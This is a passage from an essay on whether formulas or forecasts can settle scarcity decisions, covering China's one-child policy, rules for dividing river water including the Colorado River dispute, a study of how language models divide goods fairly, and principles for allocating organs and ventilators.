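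Others object that this account gives Song too much weight. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, report that the leadership was already considering a one-child policy in 1978. Chen Yun, one of the most senior leaders, called for a strict limit of one child in June 1979, and Deng Xiaoping told British visitors that October that the government was encouraging it. Song's projections reached top officials only in early 1980. Liang, who was there, also thinks Greenhalgh overstates the role of Song's group. A newsletter essay, *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, questions her account of how Song met the Club of Rome's ideas. This supposedly happened at a congress, but the essay's author found no session on population growth in its proceedings.

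The dates seem to support the critics' account of where the idea came from. Song may still have made the policy faster and stricter, because some leaders doubted it was feasible and he won over many officials at a meeting in April 1980. If so, his forecast mainly helped make a political choice look like the only option. A better computer wouldn't have prevented that, because someone still needed to ask why births would stay at three per woman and who had chosen a population of 700 million as the goal.

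### What the policy did

The limits began in the early 1970s, when a campaign called "later, longer, fewer" pushed couples to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Whyte and colleagues show that the campaign was already coercive. Local officials recorded women's menstrual cycles to catch unauthorised pregnancies early, and harassed women to get them to have abortions. At least 70 per cent of the fall in births per woman since 1970 came before the one-child policy started in 1980.

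Enforcement then became much harsher. In 1983 alone, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, and fitted 17.8 million contraceptive coils. Yet births per woman rebounded after 1980 and fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because couples had started marrying younger. From 1984 most rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl. Many parents wanted a son, and some aborted female fetuses or abandoned daughters. Between 2002 and 2008 official figures showed about 118 boys born for every 100 girls, compared with the usual 105 or 106, although some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered.

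Chinese officials say the limits prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the claim to a study that drew a straight line through birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The gap between that line and the actual rates came to 338 million births. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the whole amount to the one-child policy. Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970. By 1998 those countries averaged about 22 births per 1,000 people, well below the 28 that the study projected for China.

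Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China’s Birth Restrictions*, used the same 16 countries to calculate that China had 520 million fewer people in 2015 than it would have had without birth limits, with 400 million of the difference due to the one-child policy. Using Vietnam, which had a two-child policy, as the comparison instead, he estimated a total difference of 360 million. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, built a "synthetic China" from data on other countries. They found that if China had kept its 1970s policies, its population would have followed a statistically very similar path. Goodkind replied in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”* that they switched to a different comparison in 1979, and that they therefore never explained why China's births stayed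 below those of the 16 countries.

In *Analysis of one-child policy sparks uproar*, a *Science* news report reposted by MCLC, Greenhalgh argues that nobody can statistically separate the policy's effects from those of social change. Even with more than forty years of data, experts' estimates of what the limits achieved still differ by hundreds of millions of people. A machine forecasting the effect of such limits in advance would have even less evidence, so there would be reason to be suspicious if it gave a single number with confidence.

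The government allowed more couples to have a second child from 2013, all couples to have a second from 2016, and all to have a third from 2021. It also dropped the fines and began paying people to have children. Neither the looser limits nor the payments have had a significant effect, according to *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, and births per woman were down to 1.15 in 2021. The UN projects that China's population will be 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), which is below Song's target. His plan relied on births rising again once the population was on course, but the government hasn't yet found a way to raise them.

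### Coercion, incentives and education

China had a milder option at the time, Liang's proposal for a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births. Goodkind reports that a 1985 projection by Bongaarts and Greenhalgh showed this could have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. It would not have reduced the population to 700 million by 2080, so whether it was enough depended on which target the government chose.

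Coercion can probably reduce births quickly, as it seems to have done in China in the 1970s, but it isn't always necessary. Wang and colleagues point out that Thailand had a similar and smoother fall without it. In the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read, fertility fell from about 3.0 births per woman in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0. The economist Amartya Sen used this comparison to argue that compulsion gained China little. Kerala is a hand-picked success, though, so a typical voluntary programme might achieve less.

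A programme in Matlab, Bangladesh, provides more careful evidence. From 1977 health workers visited women at home in about half of 141 villages, offering contraception and care for mothers and children. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower there than in the other villages, and the gap lasted until 1996. The effect was much smaller than the fall in China's fertility in the 1970s, but the women could refuse, and many gained something they wanted. Schooling girls has the same advantage. It would still be justified if the forecast of scarcity turned out to be wrong, whereas a forced sterilisation can't be undone.

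Incentives are harder to judge because they vary. A small payment for attending a clinic is close to an offer of help. A large payment for sterilisation may leave a hungry couple with little real choice, while a rich couple can ignore it. Some governments have instead withheld benefits from larger families, which punishes children for their parents' decisions. Governments at the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo concluded that most such schemes had only marginally affected fertility, and that some had backfired.

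A fine can also be so large that it is no longer an incentive in the ordinary sense. Goodkind puts the typical penalty for an extra child at two to seven months' income in Vietnam and two to seven years' income in China, a sum that a family could hardly treat as the price of another child.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) that voluntary measures to limit births were bound to fail. He imagined a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share it, and an extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but does 1.5 units of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 0.15, and so gains 0.85, while the group as a whole loses 0.5. Every herder has the same reason to add cows until the pasture fails.

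Hardin thought that when society shares the cost of raising children, having them is like adding cattle to a shared pasture, and he concluded that the freedom to breed was intolerable. He rejected appeals to conscience because he thought people who listened to them would have fewer children than people who didn't, so conscience would gradually die out. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected."

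In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described real commons that communities had looked after for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. Villagers monitored one another and fined those who broke the rule. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, and penalties that started small. The people bound by the rules could usually help change them.

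Ostrom also described commons that failed. A village where everyone knows everyone else is a poor model for a country of a billion people or for the atmosphere. The villages she studied did use the mutually agreed coercion that Hardin wanted, but Törbel's rule limited cows, which damaged the grass, and left families to decide about children. Anyone who accepts Hardin's reasoning about the pasture could just as well support limits on water or fuel use as limits on having children.

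The fall in birth rates also counts against his prediction about conscience. Swiaczny gives the world average as four children per woman in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 now, and most of the countries where it fell had no limits comparable to China's.

### The right to decide

Seven months before Hardin's essay appeared, governments at a UN human rights conference in Tehran declared that parents had a basic right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. In 1974 governments meeting in Bucharest adopted the World Population Plan of Action, which extended this right to all couples and individuals and included a right to the information, education and means to act on their decision. The 1994 Cairo conference repeated that wording and added a right to make such decisions free from discrimination, coercion and violence.

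None of these documents is a binding treaty, and "responsibly" is open to interpretation. A government could claim that a responsible couple stops at one child when water is short. Because the Cairo document rejects coercion, that claim is a weak defence of fines and forced abortions, but it could still support asking couples to consider the shortage.

The right can also be defended without relying on any declaration, because a limit on births has to be enforced on somebody's body or family, and usually on a woman's body. The phrase "loss of freedom" in the last premise covers both a couple who would have liked a second child and a woman whom officials force to have an abortion. A calculation that treats these as the same kind of loss, differing only in size, rests on an assumption that many people reject.

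People who accept the right can still disagree about how strong it is. On one view, a government must never force a woman to end a pregnancy, whatever the forecast. On another, a large enough catastrophe could override the right, but ordinary gains in income could not. Under the second view, people would have to decide how large the catastrophe must be, and a machine could then report whether a forecast crossed that threshold.

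### What a perfect forecast would leave undecided

Suppose a forecaster that was never wrong gave the government three options. With no new policy, 200,000 people would die in a famine in 2070. With schooling, contraception and rationing, 20,000 would die. With a strict one-child limit, nobody would die, but 5 million couples would go without a child they wanted, and officials would force 300,000 women to have abortions.

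The forecast would remove every factual doubt about the first three premises, if "need" meant enough food to prevent a famine. It would show that the milder programme prevents nine tenths of the deaths. The government would still have to decide whether saving the other 20,000 people could justify what it would do to those women.

The machine would also have to decide how to count people who never exist. A limit on births would prevent some of the deaths forecast for 2070 by leaving enough food for people who would otherwise have starved. It would avoid others only because the people who would have died were never born. The two cases are very different on a person-affecting view, but a simple count of deaths doesn't distinguish them.

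A limit of one child per couple treats couples equally in one sense, but a couple who wanted one child gives up nothing, while a couple who wanted four gives up a great deal. The government could let couples trade permits, which would favour the rich, or exempt farmers who depend on their children in old age, as China partly did. It could also leave births unrestricted and ration fuel for the people who use the most. The forecaster could work out how much food each rule would leave per person, but the government would have to choose a rule and decide what it was prepared to do to people who refused to follow it.

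## Can a formula divide scarce water fairly?

When a river runs low, a water authority has to divide the water among people who together want more than there is. Economists call this a claims problem. *Streaming problems as (multi-issue) claims problems* (2024) defines it by the claimants, the size of each claim, and the amount to divide. The standard example is a bankrupt company that can't pay all its creditors in full.

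### Three rules for one river

Suppose three communities claim 20, 40 and 60 units of water, 120 in all, and the river can supply only 60. Three standard rules divide it like this:

- **Proportional division:** award = claim × (water available ÷ total claims). The river can cover half of the total, so each community gets half of its claim: 10, 20 and 30.
- **Equal awards:** everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. The communities get 20, 20 and 20.
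- **Equal losses:** everyone goes short by the same amount, except that nobody's award falls below zero. The shortfall is 60, so each community loses 20, and they get 0, 20 and 40.

Each rule treats the communities equally in a different respect. Proportional division gives every unit claimed the same weight, whoever claimed it. Equal awards gives each community the same amount of water, except that none gets more than it claimed. Equal losses makes most sense if the communities were entitled to their full claims, because the shortage is then a burden they should share evenly. The smallest community gets nothing under this rule and will complain, but the largest can reply that it is giving up the same amount of water.

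*Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) describes proportional division as the rule used most in practice. That may simply be because it is easy to explain.

The rules also differ in how they respond to exaggeration. If the third community doubled its claim to 120, equal awards would still give everyone 20. Proportional division would give the third community 40, up from 30. Equal losses would give it all 60 units, since the loss assigned to each of the others would be more than it had claimed. But equal awards has another weakness, because the result depends on who counts as a claimant. If the third community split into three villages claiming 20 each, each of the five claimants would get 12 units, and the villages would have 36 between them instead of 20. An authority that uses equal awards has to decide whether to treat communities, households or people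 as equals.

Two rules can also agree in one drought and disagree in the next. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes a rule that goes back to the Talmud. When there are two claimants, each concedes whatever it doesn't claim, and they split the disputed part equally. With 60 units and claims of 20 and 60, the first claimant concedes 40 and the two split the other 20, so they get 10 and 50. The economists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that only one rule for larger groups treats every pair this way. With 60 units, it gives the three communities 10, 20 and 30, the same as proportional division. With 30 it gives them 10 each, the same as equal awards, and with 90 it gives them 10, 30 and 50, the same as equal losses.

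A computer could run tests like these on any rule in seconds, which would help an authority worried about inflated claims. But the authority would still have to decide which kind of equality it owes the communities.

### When the smallest claim is for drinking water

Now suppose the claim of 20 is for a town's drinking water, the claim of 40 for orchards, and the claim of 60 for irrigating cattle feed. The equal-losses rule leaves the town with nothing to drink, and proportional division leaves it with half of what it needs. Most people would reject both, although the numbers are the same as before.

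Equal awards gives the town all its drinking water, but only because the town's claim happens to be the smallest. If the town needed 60 and the cattle farms wanted 20, the same rule would leave the town with a third of the drinking water it needs. The size of a claim shows how much water someone wants, but the authority also needs to know what will happen to them without it. A farmer who loses a season's feed can buy some elsewhere or accept compensation, but a family can't go without water for a week and be compensated afterwards.

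The obvious fix is to meet basic needs first and divide what is left. The town gets its 20 units, which leaves 40 for the orchards, which claim 40, and the cattle farms, which claim 60. Proportional division gives the orchards 16 and the cattle farms 24, equal awards gives them 20 each, and equal losses gives the orchards 10 and the cattle farms 30. The authority still has to choose a rule, but basic needs are met whichever one it chooses.

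International law supports putting basic needs first. In 2002 the UN committee that oversees the main treaty on economic and social rights said everyone is entitled to enough water for personal and domestic use, and that these uses should have priority, along with preventing starvation and disease. It also asked governments to protect the water that poor farmers need to feed themselves, so a family growing maize to eat may have a stronger claim than a business growing cattle feed. In 2010 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution recognising safe drinking water and sanitation as a human right, with 122 countries in favour, none against and 41 abstaining.

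Someone must still decide how much water a person needs. The World Health Organization suggests 50 to 100 litres a day. Johannesburg's free allowance came to about 25 litres a day per person in a household of eight, and residents of Soweto went to court for 50. In 2009 South Africa's Constitutional Court declined to set a figure and found the city's policy reasonable. A machine could estimate how many people would fall ill at 25 litres and at 50, but the city would have to decide how much illness to accept to save money or water.

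### Comparing one community's gain with another's

The rules so far use only claims. Another approach is to estimate how much each community's welfare would rise with more water, and then choose the division with the best overall result. There are three common ways to define "best":

- **Summed welfare:** make the total gain as large as possible.
- **Maximin:** make the worst-off community as well off as possible. Economists associate this rule with the philosopher John Rawls.
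- **Nash product:** multiply the communities' gains together and make the result as large as possible. This rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, always gives the same answer as adding up the logarithms of the gains.

Suppose all three communities are now farming villages with the original claims, and a village with no water has zero welfare. Each unit of water adds 2 to welfare in the first and second villages. The third has poor soil, so an assessor who looks at harvests rates its gain at 1 per unit. A second assessor rates it at 3, because the third village is also much poorer and each sack of grain matters more there.

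| Rule | Third village's gain rated at 1 | Third village's gain rated at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed welfare | 20, 40, 0 | 0, 0, 60 |
| Maximin | 15, 15, 30 | 20, 24, 16 |
| Nash product | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |

(In the second column, maximin helps the worst-off village as much as its claim allows and then helps the next worst-off.)

Summed welfare gives the third village all the water or none, depending on which assessor the authority believes. Maximin gives that village more water when its land produces less. This seems right if the soil is poor, but less so if the villagers have let their canals leak. The Nash product gives the same division in both columns, because rating a village's gains three times higher triples the product for every possible division, so the same one still has the highest product.

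*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) explains what each rule requires. To use maximin, an authority must know which community is worse off, but it doesn't need to know by how much. To add up welfare, it must be able to compare how much each community gains. The Nash product needs neither comparison, but it needs a fixed starting point from which to measure everyone's gains. It also relaxes a common requirement, that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people fare under those two.

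The starting point can matter a great deal. If the third village also has a well that yields 10 units, counting it changes the Nash division from 20 units each to 20, 25 and 15. No formula determines whether the authority should count the well.

Shilov and colleagues apply their approach to irrigation. The value of water to a farmer depends on crops, seasons and rainfall, so they argue that comparing it between different farmers isn't appropriate, and they recommend the Nash product. Because the farmers in their example hold different water rights, they give each farmer's gain a weight equal to those rights. They also measure gains from having no water at all and leave out what farmers have already spent on the season. The best division then turns out to be proportional:

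farmer's water = total water × (farmer's rights ÷ everyone's rights)

With rights of 20, 40 and 60, this again gives 10, 20 and 30. This elegant result gives regulators who can't measure farmers' benefits a reason to use a rule many already use. But it does little to show that the division is fair, because the formula uses the rights as weights. With equal weights, it would give each farmer 20. If past governments handed out the rights unfairly, the formula will reproduce the unfairness.

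Refusing to compare people's gains is also less neutral than it looks. It seems reasonable when two farms compete for water, but when a farm competes with a thirsty household, it means refusing to say that thirst is worse than a lost crop. Shilov and colleagues accept that how far to compare people can be a political decision, and giving priority to drinking water is presumably one such decision.

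### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. The states divided it in the 1922 Colorado River Compact, which assumed that the river could supply at least 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026) reports that this estimate came from unusually wet years. Use between 2020 and 2024, including evaporation, averaged 13.1 million acre-feet a year. By August 2026 the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, together held only 12.5 million acre-feet, according to the Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026).

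Forty million people using 100 litres a day each would need about 1.2 million acre-feet a year, or 9 per cent of the water that the river loses to use and evaporation. The river can therefore meet everyone's basic needs several times over, and most of the dispute is about the remaining water, which mainly goes to farms. A city could still run short if the rule for sharing cuts greatly reduced its supply.

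After years of talks, the seven states hadn't agreed on a plan, so the federal government issued its own in August 2026. Its rules for releasing water from Lake Powell read like a computer program. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, projects the lake's level on 1 October. If the projection is between 3,540 and 3,565 feet, the Bureau tests yearly releases of 8 million, 7.5 million and 7 million acre-feet, in that order, and initially plans to release the first amount that should keep the lake above 3,510 feet all year. If the outlook worsens, it can cut the release to 6 million.

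People made choices even in the projection, which uses the median forecast of inflow. There is about an even chance that less water than that will arrive, and a government more worried about a very dry year could have used a lower forecast.

The computer models did not determine how the states would share the cuts. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Shortage Allocation Model and Alternative Distribution Model Documentation* (2026) covers several possible rules, including a proportional rule and a priority rule under which users with the oldest water rights get their water first. The Imperial Irrigation District, which supplies farms in southern California, argued that the proportional options were unlawful because they ignored the priority of those rights. The Interior Department declined to adopt the divisions it had used in its modelling and said it would put agreements between the states first.

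For 2027 and 2028, the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) cut the supply to Arizona, California and Nevada from 7.5 million to 6.25 million acre-feet a year. The normal shares are 2.8 million for Arizona, 4.4 million for California and 0.3 million for Nevada. The last row below shows how the three states proposed to share the cut, and the other rows show the results of applying the textbook rules with the normal shares as claims.

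| Cut, in thousands of acre-feet | Arizona | California | Nevada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional division | 467 | 733 | 50 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Equal losses | 475 | 475 | 300 |
| The states' proposal | 760 | 440 | 50 |

Under the proposal, Nevada would lose a sixth of its normal share, which is exactly proportional, while Arizona would lose 27 per cent and California only 10 per cent. This probably reflects the priority rule, since The Water Desk's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* explains that cuts under strict priority would fall on Arizona's users with newer rights, including the canal that serves Phoenix and Tucson. An old right to irrigate a field can therefore come before a newer right to supply a city, which is almost the reverse of putting basic needs first.

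The most bitter argument is between these three states, known as the Lower Basin, and the four upstream states of the Upper Basin. The federal framework allows mandatory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports that the Upper Basin faces only voluntary targets totalling 200,000 acre-feet. The Lower Basin states call this unfair. According to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026), the Upper Basin states reply that they already use less water because less snow melts into their rivers, while the law still requires them to send a fixed amount downstream.

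A fixed amount worries them because the Upper Basin would bear the whole loss if the river shrank. Arizona officials put the requirement at 82.5 million acre-feet over ten years, or 8.25 million a year. The Upper Basin could keep 6.75 million if the river carried 15 million, but only 3.75 million if it carried 12 million. A fall of a fifth in the river would therefore cut the Upper Basin's water by more than two fifths. Sharing by percentage would cut both basins' water by the same proportion, but the Lower Basin would lose a guarantee that its cities and farms have relied on for a century.

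The head of Arizona's canal agency says in *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts* that the ten-year total has now fallen below that minimum for the first time. Upper Basin officials say they haven't broken the compact, because the weather, not their own water use, reduced the river. A model could estimate how much each contributed to the decline, but the estimate wouldn't settle whether the compact makes the Upper Basin legally responsible for dry weather, or who ought to get less water.

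Nevada sued the federal government in August 2026, and Arizona moved to join the case in October. Both states say the government's analysis is badly flawed, but KSUT's *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit* (2026) reports that Arizona wants to keep the two-year plan, partly because it makes supplies more predictable. Arizona seems to value having a settled division that it helped to negotiate, even though it takes the largest cut. None of the formulas above would favour a plan for being settled or negotiated. *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (Klepp, 2026) reports that the government made that request in early November.

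### How language models share things out

An official could also skip the formulas and ask a language model for a fair division. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested such requests on abstract items rather than water. They took ten problems from a 2007 experiment with human participants. Each problem had a few people, three to six items that can't be split, sometimes a little money, and a number for how much each person valued each item. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division, 100 times per problem, and compared the answers with the human ones.

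In one problem, three people divide three items and 5 units of money. Each person gets a suitable item, and they value these at 45, 40 and 45. If the second person gets the money, everyone has a total value of 45, but the third person envies the first, whose item the third values at 50. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy but makes the totals 45, 40 and 50. So even in this small problem, the divider must choose between equality and freedom from envy.

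Of the human participants, 55.1 per cent chose the equal division. GPT-4o chose it in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 2 per cent, and the other two models never did. In another problem, the only perfectly equal division had few other advantages. There, 32.6 per cent of people chose it, while GPT-4o chose it in one of its 100 answers and the other models never did. Overall, the models tended to choose divisions that avoided envy or waste, even when some people ended up with much more than others.

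GPT-4o and Claude answered differently when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. At least part of the difficulty for GPT-4o and Claude was probably finding an equal division. The models' explanations support this, since they often described handing out items one by one to whoever valued them most, and they included mistakes in comparing numbers.

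All four models date from 2024. Newer ones are much better at this kind of reasoning, so they may find equal divisions more easily, but that wouldn't show that they would choose them over unequal ones. The human answers aren't a standard of correctness, because people disagreed widely. Their most common type of answer across all ten problems, perfect equality with no other advantage, made up only 12.4 per cent. The participants were also dividing things that nobody needed to survive.

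The list changed which idea of fairness GPT-4o's and Claude's answers reflected, which is another example of how a model's answer can depend on the way someone asks the question.

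## Who should get the treatment, and does anyone deserve it more?

When water is scarce, everyone can get a little less, but a kidney can't be divided. If one kidney arrives for two patients, one gets it and the other stays on dialysis, in which a machine regularly filters the blood. The hospital needs an allocation principle, a rule for distributing something scarce, to choose between patients.

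### Eight principles and one kidney

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sort the main principles into four groups of two. Suppose the two patients are a 34-year-old nurse and a 60-year-old retired teacher. The nurse has waited one year and would live about 8 more years on dialysis, or 23 with the kidney. The teacher has waited four years and would live about 2 more years on dialysis, or 12 with the kidney. Twenty years ago, the teacher gave one of her own kidneys to a stranger.

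| Aim | Principle | Who gets the kidney |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Either, with equal chances |
| | First come, first served | The teacher, who has waited longer |
| Favour the worst off | Sickest first | The teacher, who would die sooner without it |
| | Youngest first | The nurse |
| Do the most good in total | Save the most lives | Either, since one kidney saves one person |
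| | Save the most years of life | The nurse, who would gain 15 years rather than 10 |
| Promote or reward usefulness | Future usefulness | The nurse, if hospitals are short of staff |
| | Past service | The teacher, who gave a kidney |

Three principles favour the nurse, three favour the teacher, and two favour neither. Two principles with the same aim can favour different people. "Sickest first" and "youngest first" are both meant to help the worst off, but under "sickest first" that is the person in most danger now, and under "youngest first" it is the person who has lived the fewest years. A doctor who wants to give the kidney to whoever has the greatest "medical need" has probably chosen "sickest first" without realising it.

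Persad and colleagues reject two of the eight outright. "First come, first served" favours people with the money and connections to hear about a treatment early and travel to it. "Sickest first" passes over patients who are fairly well today but getting worse, and who may find no organ available later. They think most of the others matter but none is enough alone, so they combine five in the "complete lives system". It gives the best chances to people aged roughly 15 to 40, takes account of how long each patient would live, gives priority to saving more people, and uses lotteries for close cases. Usefulness counts only in public health emergencies.

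The nurse would probably get the kidney under this system. It's less clear how much the teacher's gift should count, because Persad and colleagues think former organ donors seem to deserve something in return but don't include rewarding past service among their five principles. They also call the system a framework rather than an algorithm. Their graph of priority by age labels the chance of treatment only "minimum" and "maximum", with no figures in between. A machine couldn't apply the system until someone decided how far a patient's chances should fall between the ages of 34 and 60.

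### Counting years and their quality

A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a number for how good that year is. Full health scores 1, and a state no better than being dead scores 0. Suppose a year on dialysis scores 0.6 and a year with a working transplant scores 0.8. The gains are:

- **Nurse:** (23 × 0.8) − (8 × 0.6) = 13.6 QALYs
- **Teacher:** (12 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.6) = 8.4 QALYs

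Health services mostly use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to decide which treatments to fund, as NICE does for the National Health Service in England, but the same calculation can also be used to choose between two patients.

Researchers often get the quality scores by asking members of the public how much healthy life they would give up to avoid a condition. One measure used in the UK scores moderately impaired mobility at 0.85. If two patients would each gain ten years, the one with impaired mobility would gain 8.5 QALYs and the other 10, so the disabled patient would lose every such comparison. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the lower priority is a second misfortune on top of the disability. Persad and colleagues add that someone used to a wheelchair may reasonably value another year of life as much as anyone else does.

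If we fixed this by scoring a year with impaired mobility as 1, an operation that restored someone's mobility would appear to do no good. The formula uses a single number for both the value of curing an impairment and the value of keeping alive someone who has it. A health service could separate the two by counting every year of life saved as 1 and using the quality scores only for improvements. That would treat disabled patients as equals, but it would also count a year of permanent unconsciousness as a full year unless someone set a cutoff. In *An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues (2020) say a society could defensibly set one at severe impairments such as late dementia, though this might be unlawful in some countries.

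### A fair innings

QALYs take no account of how much life a patient has already had. According to the fair innings argument, named after a player's turn at batting in cricket, everyone should have the chance to live a reasonable span, and people who would die short of it have a stronger claim to treatment.

How much the fair innings argument helps the nurse depends on the version. With a simple cut-off at 70, neither patient has had a fair innings, so the argument favours neither. The economist Alan Williams preferred to measure how far short of a normal lifespan each patient would fall without treatment. If a normal lifespan is 80, the nurse would fall short by 38 years and the teacher by 18.

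An obvious objection to favouring the young is that it discriminates against older people. Persad and colleagues reply that age is unlike race or sex because everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule that favours the young favours each of us at some point. This is a good reply if the rule has been in force all our lives. But if a hospital adopts it this year, today's 65-year-olds will get lower priority without having had higher priority when they were young.

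Measuring the shortfall also requires choosing whose lifespan counts as normal. Men die younger than women on average, so comparing everyone with the same span would tend to favour men, an implication that Williams took seriously. Few supporters of the argument would give the youngest patients the highest priority. Persad and colleagues rank adolescents above infants, although infants have had less life, because adolescents have plans and have received years of care and education that an early death would waste.

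### Should the numbers count?

The rule "save the most lives" didn't help choose between the nurse and the teacher, but in other cases it often does. Persad and colleagues point out that surgeons sometimes give one patient a heart, lungs and a liver that could have saved three other people. Most people think saving three lives should come before saving one, but the philosopher John Taurek disagreed in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977).

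Taurek imagined a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth of it each. He would toss a coin. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Each of the six would lose the same thing, their life.
2. Nobody would lose five lives. Each of the five would lose one, just as David would.
3. So no person on either side has more to lose than any person on the other.
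4. Equal concern for each of them therefore means giving each an equal chance, which a coin toss does.

Taurek also pointed out that if David owned the drug, he could keep it for himself without wronging anyone. That would be puzzling if five deaths were a worse outcome than one and everyone had to prevent the worse outcome.

Critics reply with a smaller case. If one person is on each side, a coin toss is fair. If a second person is then added to one side, Taurek would still toss the coin, and the added person can complain that we are acting as if she weren't there. Taurek could answer that she gets the same even chance as everyone else. But her complaint has some force, because another life at stake should presumably make a difference to a fair procedure.

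Savulescu and colleagues use a "veil of ignorance" argument. If the six people didn't know which of them was David, saving the five would give each a five-in-six chance of living, while tossing a coin would give each a one-in-two chance. They also report a survey in which 88 of 90 people chose to rescue five drowning people rather than one, and the other two tossed a coin. The survey shows that Taurek's view is unpopular, which he knew. The argument about chances is better, but David may ask why he should accept an agreement made in ignorance when he already knows he is David. Someone who finds both sides persuasive could hold a weighted lottery, with five chances in six for the group and one in six for David.

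The question can be settled inside a formula without anyone discussing it. Savulescu and colleagues propose that hospitals short of ventilators rank patients by:

chance of survival ÷ (expected length of treatment ÷ average length of treatment)

A patient who has a 50 per cent chance of survival but needs a ventilator for ten days, when the average is five, scores 25 per cent, because the ventilator could treat two average patients in that time. Anyone who uses this formula has decided that the number of people saved matters.

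### Did the patient cause the illness?

Desert is what a person is owed because of what they have done, as distinct from what they need or would gain. (Savulescu and colleagues use the word more loosely when they suggest that young people deserve more life because they have had less, since nobody is young because of something they did.)

Suppose one liver arrives for two patients who would gain equally from it. One has cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, after years of heavy drinking. The other has an inherited disease. The argument for putting the drinker second has five premises:

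1. His drinking caused his illness.
2. He could have avoided it.
3. He knew the risk.
4. Someone who knowingly and avoidably causes their own need has a weaker claim than someone who didn't.
5. The difference is big enough to decide who gets the liver.

The first premise is true but leaves out luck. Only a minority of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis. If two friends drank the same amount for twenty years and only one fell ill, their choices were equally bad, yet a rule that penalises people for causing their own illness would affect only one of them.

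Control over drinking is a matter of degree. In twin studies, genes account for about half of the variation in people's risk of alcohol dependence, and many people start drinking heavily as teenagers. But many dependent drinkers do stop, so we can't conclude that they have no control. Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler, two doctors who argued in 1991 for giving such patients lower priority, held them responsible for failing to get treatment, not for becoming dependent. That seems fairer, but it means the hospital must find out whether each patient had access to treatment and was well enough to seek it.

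People's knowledge of the risks varies just as much. Someone who started smoking in 1950 knew far less about the danger than someone who started in 1990. A drinker may know that alcohol can damage the liver without knowing that it is damaging his own, because cirrhosis often causes no symptoms until it is advanced.

Even a patient who had full control over his drinking and full knowledge of the risks could object that denying him the liver is out of proportion, since drinking is legal and he will probably die without the transplant. He could also ask why the hospital singles out drinking. If it applied the principle consistently, it would have to ask how each candidate for the last intensive care bed was injured, and rank the motorcyclist below the pedestrian.

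A penalty should follow a wrong, be proportionate to it, and come from someone with the authority to punish. Cirrhosis meets none of these conditions, though some people feel that heavy drinkers deserve it. It kills kind people who drank, while cruel people with healthy livers escape it. Surgeons also have no authority to punish drinkers by withholding treatment.

A better argument doesn't involve punishment. Someone must go without the liver, and if everything else is equal, it seems fairer for the loss to fall on the person who could have avoided it. This supports using responsibility to break a tie, but not much more, and only if the hospital can reliably establish whether patients knew the risks and had control over their behaviour. Persad and colleagues warn that investigating how patients have lived can be slow, intrusive and demeaning. A machine with access to someone's medical notes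 and shopping records could do it quickly, but it would be more intrusive.

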